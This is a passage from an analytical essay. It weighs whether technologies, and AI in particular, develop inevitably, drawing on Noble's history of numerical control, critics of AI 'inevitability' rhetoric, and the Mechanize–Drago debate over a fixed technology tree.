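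John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, had a different idea, which became numerical control. The Air Force took it up in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952. A programmer starts from the drawing of the part, describes its shape mathematically and calculates the path the cutting tool must follow. He then breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of small steps and codes them as numbers on a tape. To round off a corner, a machinist using record-playback turns the cranks and watches the metal, while a programmer using numerical control works out a series of positions along the curve and need never touch the machine.

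The two methods had very unequal support. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker would invest its own money. In 1955 the promoters of numerical control persuaded the Air Force to change an order for older machines. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. It also backed a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained staff. Firms that wanted military contracts had to adopt APT. Noble thinks that for a decade this held back the simpler languages that small workshops could have managed.

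Record-playback had no comparable customer. A leading maker of numerical controls bought Gisholt and shelved its record-playback system. GE demonstrated its own system to toolmakers and aircraft companies, but they showed little enthusiasm. GE's popular tape control could still record and play back in the 1950s, but the manuals soon stopped mentioning this feature.

Noble gives several ordinary reasons for this. Buyers expected numerical control to save more on the fixtures and templates that hold and guide the work, and on the wages of the people who made them. The subsidies also attracted manufacturers. But he puts most weight on managers' desire to control the shop floor. Machinists set the pace of work because they ran the machines, and they often held back to protect their piece rates or to make a job last. In 1946 machinists led the largest strike in GE's history. GE's engineers began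 their automation project soon afterwards and kept it secret.

Lowell Holmes, the engineer in charge, had been reading a magazine article about machines that never tire or ask for more pay, but the machine he then built still needed a machinist to teach it. One visitor to a demonstration objected, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Another GE engineer, who had worked on both Holmes's system and numerical control, told Noble that numerical control put the process in the hands of management, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

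Management got much less than it wanted. Cutting tools wear down and castings spring out of shape, so someone has to keep adjusting the machine. Noble found operators running at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent. Others locked the speed dials, and then had trouble producing usable parts. Employers who had put unskilled workers on the machines soon reversed that decision.

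Later machines had small computers that let operators edit the program on the spot. GE did not allow this at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which made similar products on the same types of machine, operators routinely edited programs, and one programmer told Noble that the operators knew best. Kongsberg had an unusually strong union, which had hired its own computer scientists to study new systems. The comparison suggests that even after a company has chosen a machine, workers and managers still have much to settle about how it will affect their jobs.

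### What historians have disputed

Noble's book had a polarised reception. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that the labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, thought Noble's dogmatism did his thesis a disservice. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but criticised its chronology and its neglect of economic explanations.

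The most serious rival explanation is that firms bought what they expected to be cheaper, and control mattered only so far as it saved money. Noble anticipated this. A machine can raise profits by making more parts an hour or by stopping workers from resisting. If we count both as "efficiency", he argues, we can no longer tell a better machine from an armed guard hired to break a strike. That is a good reason to distinguish these two sources of profit, but it does not show that control was the main motive in this case. MacKenzie points out that Marx's theory does not imply that employers want control for its own sake. Supervisors cost money, and some employers do better by trusting their workers.

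Noble has better evidence for the importance of the Air Force than for that of class conflict. The purchases and the change to the order are documented, but much of his evidence about managers' motives comes from interviews some twenty-five years later. If the Air Force was paying, contractors had reason to buy numerical control whatever they felt about machinists. As a rough comparison, Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop numerical control, all of which the firms abandoned because the expected market never appeared. British managers also faced strong unions, so if a wish for control had been enough to sell the machines, the firms should have found buyers.

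Others question whether numerical control harmed machinists at all. In 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, the president of a toolmaking company. He wrote that most of the machines were in small workshops, which liked them for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows refuted the first claim with a 1983 survey, in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled machines. But these plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so numerical control was by then no more concentrated in large factories than machine tools in general. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, reviewed research from several countries and found that automation generally seemed to enhance skills more than replace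 them. This evidence weakens the idea that numerical control must deskill workers, but it does little to explain why the Air Force and its contractors chose it in the 1950s, when it was far more expensive.

### A criterion for social choice

MacKenzie recommends looking for cases where a design could have been different and then asking why people chose the one they did. We can turn this into a criterion. A design embodies a social choice if three conditions hold:

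1. A workable alternative existed.
2. The alternative lost.
3. The reasons for its loss were not only technical.

A technical advantage, such as greater accuracy or less wasted steel, would give anyone who used the machine a reason to prefer it, whereas weakening a union is a reason for some people to want the machine and for others to oppose it. Lower cost can be either kind of reason, because a machine may be cheaper if it uses less power or if it lets the owner replace a well-paid worker with a badly paid one.

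MacKenzie retells the case of Cyrus McCormick II, a Chicago manufacturer of farm machinery who in the 1880s installed new moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more, so he would not have adopted them for technical reasons alone. He gave them up after three years, by which time they had broken the moulders' union.

Numerical control is a less clear case, but it meets the conditions for ordinary metalworking. Record-playback was accurate to a thousandth of an inch and could copy the work a machinist could do, which Noble estimates was more than 90 per cent of metalworking. A 1968 British study found six such machines in use, whose operators had kept their pay and their control of the work. Makers of industrial robots relied on the same method for years. Record-playback lost partly because a single buyer with unusual needs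 paid for numerical control, which would satisfy the third condition even if managers had never worried about machinists. We don't know whether record-playback would have been better in the long run, since nobody spent $62 million on improving it, and choosing numerical control could have been sensible as well as social.

The criterion fails for the parts that the Air Force cared about most. Its new high-speed aircraft needed wing sections and engine blades with complicated curves, often in metals that were hard to cut. To make some of them, a machine had to move along four or five axes. Record-playback can only repeat what a machinist has first done by hand, and Noble concedes that neither manual methods nor record-playback could make these parts. Numerical control was therefore chosen for this work for technical reasons, since there was no workable alternative.

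A supporter of Noble might reply that an alternative could have gone unnoticed. MacKenzie warns that people with an interest in a design tend to call it technically necessary, and that this habit can blind even disinterested engineers to alternatives. So failing to find one is weak evidence that none existed. For the aircraft parts, though, we also know why record-playback could not work. If there was a social choice here, it was in the decision to build such aircraft, and in the Air Force's insistence that contractors use APT for simpler parts as well.

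## The case that "AI is inevitable" hides choices, step by step

David Noble identified the customer who paid for numerical control and the engineers whose rival method lost. Critics of the claim that AI is inevitable want to do the same for AI. They think particular people chose its present course, and that calling it inevitable discourages the public from asking who those people are. Marxist and non-Marxist critics make similar cases but disagree about how much would have to change.

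### The critics

In *The inevitability fetish* (2026), the political theorist Jodi Dean argues that the word "inevitable" combines three messages: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build, adopt and extend it as fast as you can. Nobody can stop death either, she argues, but only a monster would conclude that we ought to spread it as quickly as possible.

Dean suspects that technological determinism rests on a belief about human nature, that the strong will always pursue strength and the wealthy will always pursue wealth. So when an executive calls AI inevitable, she hears "we can do this and will do this". The same grammar can express a prediction, as in "I'm going to be sick", or a decision, as in "I'm going to take a walk". If Dean is right, the public has mistaken a decision for a prediction.

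Dean is a communist, but the essay contains little Marxist theory. She names Thucydides, Machiavelli, Hobbes and Nietzsche as guides to the present and does not cite Marx. She uses "fetish" to mean something that covers up an absence, in this case the absence of any certainty about AI. That is closer to Freud's use of the word than to Marx's.

John Bellamy Foster, the sociologist who edits the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, uses "fetishism" in Marx's sense of commodity fetishism. In *The Fetishism of AI* (2026, republished in Janata Weekly), he says that two ideas together make the expansion of AI seem unstoppable. The first is that AI is pure computational logic, separate from mines, data centres and workers. The second is that the market is natural, which makes it seem obvious that any new technology will serve the accumulation of capital. Foster draws much of his account of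 the first idea from Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who calls the belief that AI is both magical and certain in its predictions "enchanted determinism".

Foster's Marxism is clearest in his attention to the people who do the work. In 2022 OpenAI relied on outsourced workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to read and label tens of thousands of items about child abuse, rape and similar subjects to help keep such material out of ChatGPT's responses. A user who finds the chatbot polite will probably assume that politeness is a trait of the model, though it results partly from an employment relation.

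In *Digital Reification and the Future of Critical Thought*, Peter Hudis (2026) returns directly to Lukács and asks what we can learn from the theory of reification about human thinking when machines increasingly manipulate it. This worry is different from the one about inevitability, but if he is right, people who hand their thinking to AI systems will also find it harder to question those systems.

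James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes much the same case as Dean without Marxist theory. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he writes that when technology leaders say we can't stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which companies and journalists repeat a speculative scenario until it feels like destiny. Investors then put in money because general AI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms.

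We can reconstruct a single argument from these writers, though none of them sets it out in this form:

1. Identifiable people decide the course of AI.
2. Claims of inevitability present that course as a property of the technology.
3. Presenting it this way arises from the position of the people who decide, and protects that position.
4. Recognising this widens what other people can do about AI.

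### Who decides

The first step involves a small group of people. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) defines an "AI executive elite" with direct power over the funding, development and use of AI, and names 19 members. The list covers the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and the managing partners of the large investment firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic. It adds Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

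The money is similarly concentrated. According to Bloomberg figures cited by Foster, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together made capital investments of $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned $650 billion for 2026. Twenty-one other American companies, including the largest carmakers and railways, ExxonMobil and Walmart, planned a combined $180 billion. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues add in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) that the people who fund and develop AI work through networks of power and wealth and try to sustain them.

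It is harder to show that these people are free to decide otherwise. O'Sullivan describes how, in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. The board had the legal authority to do this, but Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and employees threatened to leave en masse. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was about profit all along. The episode also weakens the first step, because the people with formal power used it and failed, and a different board might have failed too.

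Lukács would have expected this, since he thought the entrepreneur differs from the machine-minder only in degree. Horning goes further in *The reified mind*, drawing on Lukács to argue that capital is "always compelled" to use technology for ultimately the same purposes, whatever a particular technology can do. If that were strictly true, nobody would be deciding anything, and the first step would fail on Marxist grounds.

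The critics need a position between these two, in which executives make real decisions within limits that other people keep in place. On that view, much of AI's course is conditionally necessary. Competition mainly determines how tight the limits are, and the argument from rivals is the most serious reply to the critics.

Dean also thinks AI could have gone differently. She asks whether the development of graphics cards for video games had to lead to advances in deep learning, the method behind today's models, and whether those advances had to lead to a drive to scale up as fast as possible. She credits Karen Hao's book on the industry with a powerful case for other paths. Her first question concerns an accident of timing, since another fast chip might have served later, while her second concerns spending decisions for which people can be held responsible.

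### What the speakers treat as fixed

The best evidence on the second step comes from US Senate hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified over about 15 hours, and the largest group came from technology companies. Leach sorted the testimony into themes, a few lines at a time, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies need a free hand to build AI that reflects American values.

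William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and software can travel anywhere at the press of a button. This is true of published algorithms and released models, but not of the chips needed to train new models, and Nvidia sells those chips.

Senator Cory Booker used the same image, saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents such echoes as senators adopting the industry's understanding. But Booker spoke in the first hearing and Dally in the third, so Booker did not get this phrase from Dally. Both men probably got it from general talk about AI.

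Leach's most important example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. In the second hearing, Blumenthal mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to the Gold Rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold, no rules, and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen.

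The Gold Rush is an odd comparison for someone who thinks the technology is moving by itself, because a rush consists of people, and senators can supply the missing rules. Blumenthal seems to have made a slightly different mistake by forecasting something that depended partly on him, like a man who is asked whether he will go to the gym this year and estimates the probability. One senator can't pass a law, though, and his forecast of what Congress would do was right.

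Leach also overstates her case when she writes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies. At the first hearing, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. An agency that can refuse licenses limits companies, even if neither man wanted a pause.

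Leach quotes representative passages but does not count them, so her study shows that the idea of inevitability was present, not how common it was. She also finds that industry witnesses made two claims that seem to contradict each other: that AI is unstoppable, and that it is so fragile that strict regulation would stall it. The claims are compatible only if the witnesses meant that AI will come anyway, and that regulation affects whether it comes from America. In that case, they were treating the behaviour of people in other countries as fixed.

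Pérez-Urbina looked at what the executives themselves write. He selected 14 essays, blog posts and book chapters published between 2017 and 2025, two each by Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and three investors, and coded them sentence by sentence. In ten of them, the author both promised a near-utopian future and described technology as the engine of progress. Those ten texts do not necessarily all claim inevitability, because his code covers any sentence that calls technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress.

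He also found exceptions. In essays published in 2024, Suleyman and Amodei directly challenged the idea that technology inevitably brings progress. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, wanted technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms for keeping AI under society's control. So some of the people who make decisions about AI publicly acknowledge that there are choices to make.

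One of Pérez-Urbina's examples suggests that people can disappear from a story even when its sentences have human subjects. In a 2024 essay, Altman summed up human history by saying that "we have figured out how to melt sand", turn it into chips and end up with AI. Pérez-Urbina points out that this draws a straight line from early science to AI. Altman's "we" also includes thousands of years of human beings, which makes it easy to lose sight of the few who are now deciding what to build with the chips.

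The governments of China, the United States, France and Germany have also presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force in policy documents, according to a comparison by Bareis and Katzenbach cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). The paper itself compares three manifestos and finds determinism in all of them. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments halt it; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms to marginalised people. The paper finds determinism in DAIR's manifesto because DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

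That finding depends on a very loose definition. "This will happen unless we act" is the usual form of a warning, and people who give warnings generally hope to be proved wrong. MIRI would hardly campaign for an international "off switch" if it thought nothing could stop AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger point when they complain that each group recognises only its own way out.

The second step therefore needs some rewording. Speakers often treat AI's course as given, but they are as likely to assume that the conduct of rivals, foreign governments or Congress is fixed as that the technology is. This still hides choices behind other people's conduct, so an answer has to show that those people could also act differently.

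### Whose interests the claim serves

The third step contains two claims, one about where talk of inevitability comes from and one about what it does.

Someone raising money for AI has an obvious reason to call it inevitable. Pérez-Urbina also found that the same people's writing changed with their circumstances. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, investment in AI rose sharply and Washington shifted its focus from safety to competition with China. Over the period he studied, five of the seven writers became more confident that technology is the answer to social problems. But he had only two texts from each, and he warns that a different audience or occasion could explain the difference.

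An explanation from interests doesn't account for the many people who say the same thing without having the interest. Booker had no AI company to finance. Dean mainly complains about people on the left who believe in inevitability, and she can only say that they are "echoing the will and desire of the strong". Reification explains them better. In the four-part test drawn from Lukács, everyday practice has to keep producing the appearance, whether or not anyone asserts it. A teacher whose school has bought an AI system, and whose pupils already use another one at home, doesn't need Altman to tell her that it's coming, because nobody around her seems to have decided anything.

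The Marxist and non-Marxist versions really differ here. O'Sullivan mostly describes propaganda, whereas Foster and Lukács describe an appearance that would persist even after people exposed it as misleading. The executives' speeches fit O'Sullivan's description and the teacher's experience fits Foster and Lukács's, so the critics probably need both.

Some evidence about the effects of calling an outcome inevitable comes from psychology. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost varied what people believed about the candidates' chances of winning. As either candidate's chances seemed to rise, both Democrats and Republicans found him more desirable, even when he was the other party's candidate. People without a party, who presumably cared less, showed no such effect. Kay and his colleagues think people make the best of what they expect to have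 to live with.

Kristin Laurin found something similar outside the laboratory. She measured attitudes just before and just after a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new smoking restrictions in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case, people viewed the change more favorably once it took effect, although they had known for some time that it was coming. If AI works the same way, deploying it increases acceptance more than announcing it does.

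In another experiment, Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who heard that the change was definite viewed it more favourably than people who were told nothing about its likelihood. Those who heard that it would probably happen, but might not, were more hostile. So calling something inevitable may help its promoters only while the audience is fully convinced, and could stiffen resistance if listeners suspect that it could still be avoided.

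These experiments all concerned elections, bans and traffic rules, so applying their results to AI is an inference. People can avoid some uses of AI much more easily than they can avoid a speed limit. Pérez-Urbina and Leach don't provide the missing evidence, because they studied speakers rather than effects on audiences.

Even if the third step is entirely right, it does not show that AI can be stopped. Altman's position is a good reason not to accept inevitability on his word, but it does not refute any argument that he or anyone else has made for it.

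### How the claim can pay for its own truth

Dean's most original point is that calling AI inevitable helps to make it so. Technology leaders need money for the data, computing power and energy that advanced AI requires, and they raise it by telling investors that AI is coming. If they stopped saying so, she argues, the funding would shrink and AI would become less inevitable.

Suppose, to simplify, that a new model costs $10 billion and ten investors could each put in $1 billion. If all ten invest, the model works and each gets back $2 billion. If even one holds out, the project fails and the others lose their money. Each investor then does best to invest if she thinks there is a better than even chance that the other nine will. With the same chips and algorithms, the model gets built if the investors are confident and doesn't if they are doubtful, so either expectation proves justified.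 A speech that raises everyone's estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 per cent can therefore get the model built.

This argument is stronger than the charge of propaganda, because seeing through the claim of inevitability doesn't help much. An investor who has read Dean and agrees should still invest if she expects the others to. She is like Marx's weaver, who can understand prices and still gets only half a coat. Because the process depends on expectations, it can also run backwards. If confidence fell far enough, each investor would have reason to pull out, which counts against calling the process inevitable.

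However, investors' confidence can sustain the loop only if the technology would work once funded. Ten investors who believed in a perpetual-motion machine would lose their money whatever they believed about one another. Dean's argument therefore assumes that spending more money produces better models, so it doesn't show that AI progress is an illusion.

There is fairly good evidence that expectations have driven the spending. Foster reports that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Tesla spent $561 billion on AI in 2023–2025 and took in $35 billion from it. New Left Review's *After AI* attributes the surge of investment in American technology companies to anticipation of an AI "revolution".

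But expecting AI to be profitable is different from believing it is inevitable. Inevitability alone is a poor pitch to investors, because if the technology will arrive without my money, I could wait and buy the product. The pitch works when the speaker adds that whoever invests early will own the technology. A start-up that depends on outside funding has to make that case constantly. Google and Meta have less need to because they make large profits from advertising, and they are among the biggest spenders on AI. Dean's account therefore probably fits OpenAI better than the industry as a whole.

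### What recognising the choices makes possible

The fourth step assumes, though the critics seldom say so, that the people who decide could choose differently and make their choice last. The OpenAI board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make that decision last. Lukács himself warned that exposing a fiction doesn't abolish it in practice.

Recognition can still remove one obstacle. A legislator who believes that nothing can slow AI won't draft a bill to slow it, or find out what that bill would have achieved. O'Sullivan lists options that people can consider again once they stop thinking this way, including public ownership of computing resources, a duty on developers to prove that a system is safe before release, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He also points to existing projects, such as indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that insist on collective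 control of data about their peoples. These projects show that people can govern data on other terms, but not that anyone can build a rival to the leading models on those terms or persuade the companies to stop.

Foster draws a more radical conclusion. He says that the path ahead is "ultimately up to us", but also that attempts to control AI under monopoly capitalism point to the need for a revolutionary movement towards socialism. For a reader who doesn't expect a revolution soon, this comes close to conceding that AI is unstoppable for now. Foster's more hopeful example is China, where companies must register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public and must label deepfakes. But these rules govern deployment, and Foster himself says that China rivals the United States in AI development, so his example supports shaping AI much more than slowing it.

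The critics share a vocabulary but disagree here. O'Sullivan thinks ordinary democratic politics could be enough if citizens stopped believing in destiny, whereas Foster thinks the economic system has to change. Accepting the first three steps doesn't settle which of them is right.

### When the charge explains everything

A critic who looks for hidden interests can always find them. On this theory, an executive who says AI is unstoppable is concealing his choices. If he warns that AI is dangerous, O'Sullivan says he is making himself indispensable, and if his company emphasises safety, as Anthropic does, O'Sullivan calls it "safety theatre". Pérez-Urbina approves of the more balanced essays by Amodei and Suleyman, but then asks whether their moderation could be a subtler way to keep the industry in charge. Any of these suspicions may be correct, but together they mean that nothing an executive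 could say would count as evidence against the theory.

Critics can avoid this problem by making claims that could turn out false. For example, Dean's account of fund-raising implies that companies that depend on outside money will talk about inevitability more than companies that don't, and that they will do so more when they are looking for investors. Someone could check this by coding speeches as Pérez-Urbina did and comparing their dates with the companies' fund-raising. Dean notes that Altman had just adopted a more optimistic tone about jobs while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. One remark proves little, but more evidence of this kind would help test her account.

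Several critics also weaken their case by tying it to doubts about what AI can do. O'Sullivan notes that, since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and treats superintelligence as largely a story that serves power. Leach writes that AI models copy and do not learn. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, classed all existing systems as domain-specific tools and denied that language models are general-purpose in any meaningful sense. Progress since then has made these judgements out of date. Foster, following Crawford, expects models to degrade as they are trained on their own output, but they have kept improving while developers trained them partly on machine-generated text.

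None of this bears on who decides. The self-acting mule spun good yarn, and mill owners still chose to install it. Rehak's argument doesn't depend on his view of the models. He objects to calling AI systems autonomous agents because this diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and use them. That objection would hold even if the systems had purposes of their own, just as a dog's owner is answerable for it although the dog has a will. If anything, powerful AI makes the critics' question more urgent, because it would matter little who controlled a technology that didn't work.

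## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think it makes little difference who controls AI. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil were all researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. When Besiroglu announced the company, Fortune reported, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor. An essay the three founders published in October 2025 amounts to a defence against such charges, since building something does little harm if others would soon have built it anyway.

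### Two theses

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. The paper's first thesis is that the tree of technologies is "discovered, not forged". Each technology needs earlier ones, as a telescope needs ground lenses, and nobody designed these dependencies. The idea is familiar from the game *Civilization*, in which players research one technology to unlock the next. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to draw the real tree. The drawing so far includes over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links between them.

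Even if the technology tree is fixed, people might still choose which branches to follow, so Barnett and his colleagues need a second thesis, that humanity does not choose its path through the tree. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. They acknowledge that people have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that restraint is easy when a substitute works nearly as well, as coal does for nuclear power, or when the benefits would take many decades to arrive, as with cloning. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they say, efforts to prevent it fail.

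Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers entirely is such a technology. A better vacuum helps a cleaner, but each room still needs a cleaner in it. A robot that works alone removes this limit, since a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nearly every job, and conclude that AI agents that replace people will outcompete AI tools that only assist them.

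The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because Barnett and his colleagues allow that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and deny only that they can give it up altogether. On their view, people can affect when the technology arrives, and the company exists to make it arrive sooner.

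### What simultaneous invention shows

The main evidence offered for a fixed order is that people often invent the same thing at about the same time without knowing of each other. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

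The American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance. More recently, the law professor Mark Lemley cited surveys of hundreds of important technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and wrote that two or more teams had independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his facts about Thomas Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. Even if the critics are right about those cases, there are many others.

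When several people independently make the same invention or discovery, it shows that it was within reach with the knowledge and equipment of the time. How much more it shows depends on what they found. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's entries are discoveries about nature or mathematics. For example, four people discovered sunspots in 1611, which is unsurprising because the spots already existed and the telescope was new. The final group, practical mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, has only thirteen entries. People who independently invent a typewriter can arrange its keys differently, a freedom that astronomers discovering Neptune don't have.

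Being possible also doesn't determine when a technology arrives. Ogburn and Thomas list Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, from 1865, alongside those of three botanists who arrived at them in 1900. That three people did so in one year suggests someone was bound to by then, but biologists had managed without Mendel's results for 35 years. Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, and the British Air Ministry was not interested. Asterisk describes a more extreme case, the hourglass. People in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and Egyptians had water clocks long before that, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europeans already had mechanical clocks.

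Lists of inventions also leave out whatever nobody invented. Suppose a hundred inventions are possible, and each of a hundred inventors picks one at random and succeeds. On average, 26 inventions will have two or more inventors, 37 will have exactly one, and 37 will have none. The historian Derek de Solla Price made much the same calculation in the 1960s, using apples on a tree. A historian would see 63 inventions, over 40 per cent of them made more than once, and might conclude that inventions are inevitable, even though 37 possible ones never appeared.

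The same calculation also supports Mechanize's argument. If a hundred inventors choose again from the same hundred inventions, only about 13 will remain uninvented after the second round, and fewer than one after the fifth. And if Lemley is right that nearly every invention has several inventors, there must be enough inventors that they miss very little.

But inventors go where there is money and where other people are already working, rather than choosing at random. If ninety of the hundred inventors crowd onto the same ten inventions, nearly all of those ten will have several inventors, and at least eighty of the other inventions will have none. We should therefore expect frequent simultaneous invention if only one path were open, but also if several were open and someone had paid most people to take the same one.

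A better test would be to run history twice. Kelly (2010), a technology writer, suggested that inventions would then appear in a very similar order. The Americas are the closest thing to a second run, because their peoples developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated farming, gridded streets, currency, tax officials and a king. These similarities are strong evidence that some ways of feeding and ruling many people work much better than others.

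They also say that separated civilisations independently developed the wheel. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long, also without wheeled vehicles. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago objects that handcarts and wheelbarrows don't need any. The idea of the wheel therefore appeared on both sides of the Atlantic, but wheeled transport, the use that made it important, appeared on only one. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas collects similar surprising cases and concludes that the technology tree has more viable branches than we would naively assume, though he asks how far premodern cases apply to modern technology.

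### Whether every possible technology arrives eventually

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture allows for many accidents along the way.

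His reasoning resembles the later rounds in the example of the hundred inventors. Even if nobody funds research on a capability, knowledge and instruments keep improving elsewhere, until the neglected technology takes very little effort to build or another technology provides the same capability. A ban might therefore hold while a project needs ten thousand engineers but fail once it needs only ten.

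Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, not particular designs, such as one model of aeroplane. He says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do. Having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. He also allows that history may contain forks that lead to quite different technical systems. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that AI will come soon, that it will consist of language models, or that private companies will own it.

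Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to ever achieve. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though science and technology in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that such a ban would fail, so the conjecture can't be used as evidence that it would. Bostrom does give a reason to expect a ban to become harder to keep as the technology becomes easier to build.

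### Changing the order

Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones and that people often converge on the same inventions, but he denies that this fixes the order among technologies that are possible at the same time. For example, he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. He thinks governments and companies have deliberately sped up safer or more useful technologies before, an approach called differential technological development.

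One of his examples is renewable energy. Solar power could not at first compete with coal, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they produced more of them, and it now competes on cost. Another is the Apollo programme, in which the American government paid to put people on the moon long before any business would have. The programme also provided an early market for integrated circuits.

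These examples show that money can bring a chosen technology forward, perhaps by decades. They are weaker evidence that it can hold a rival technology back. The world went on burning coal while solar panels became cheaper, and solar power succeeded because it delivered the same electricity. Drago wants AI that assists people to displace AI that replaces them, as solar power is displacing coal. Barnett and his colleagues would answer that AI that assists people is not an equivalent product, because it still needs a person to work with.

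Drago replies that tools for individuals have more customers, so their makers will learn faster, and that people will pay a good deal to stay employable. He also suggests building very capable systems for narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His evidence that assistance is the better product is badly out of date, because he relied on a forecast that AI agents would be unreliable at best in 2025, and agents have since become much more capable. His point about narrow systems has held up better, since a company that wants to know a protein's shape doesn't need a general-purpose system.

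Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building personal AI models of the kind he recommends, so both sides of this dispute are recruiting. He mocks Mechanize for recruiting, saying that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable needn't do anything. His objection is unfair to people who claim only that the end is fixed and want to reach it sooner.

His complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable is better. If people develop a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology's advantage was decisive, and if they don't, that it can't have been. Estimating the advantage before knowing the outcome would partly solve this problem. Barnett and colleagues define a decisive advantage as quick, overwhelming, and without a substitute, so someone could check whether governments have ever held back a technology that had one. But no evidence could count against the claim that a technology will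 arrive eventually, unless the claim includes a date.

### How AI came about

Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that nobody had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the invention followed its prerequisite within about two years, much as their theory predicts.

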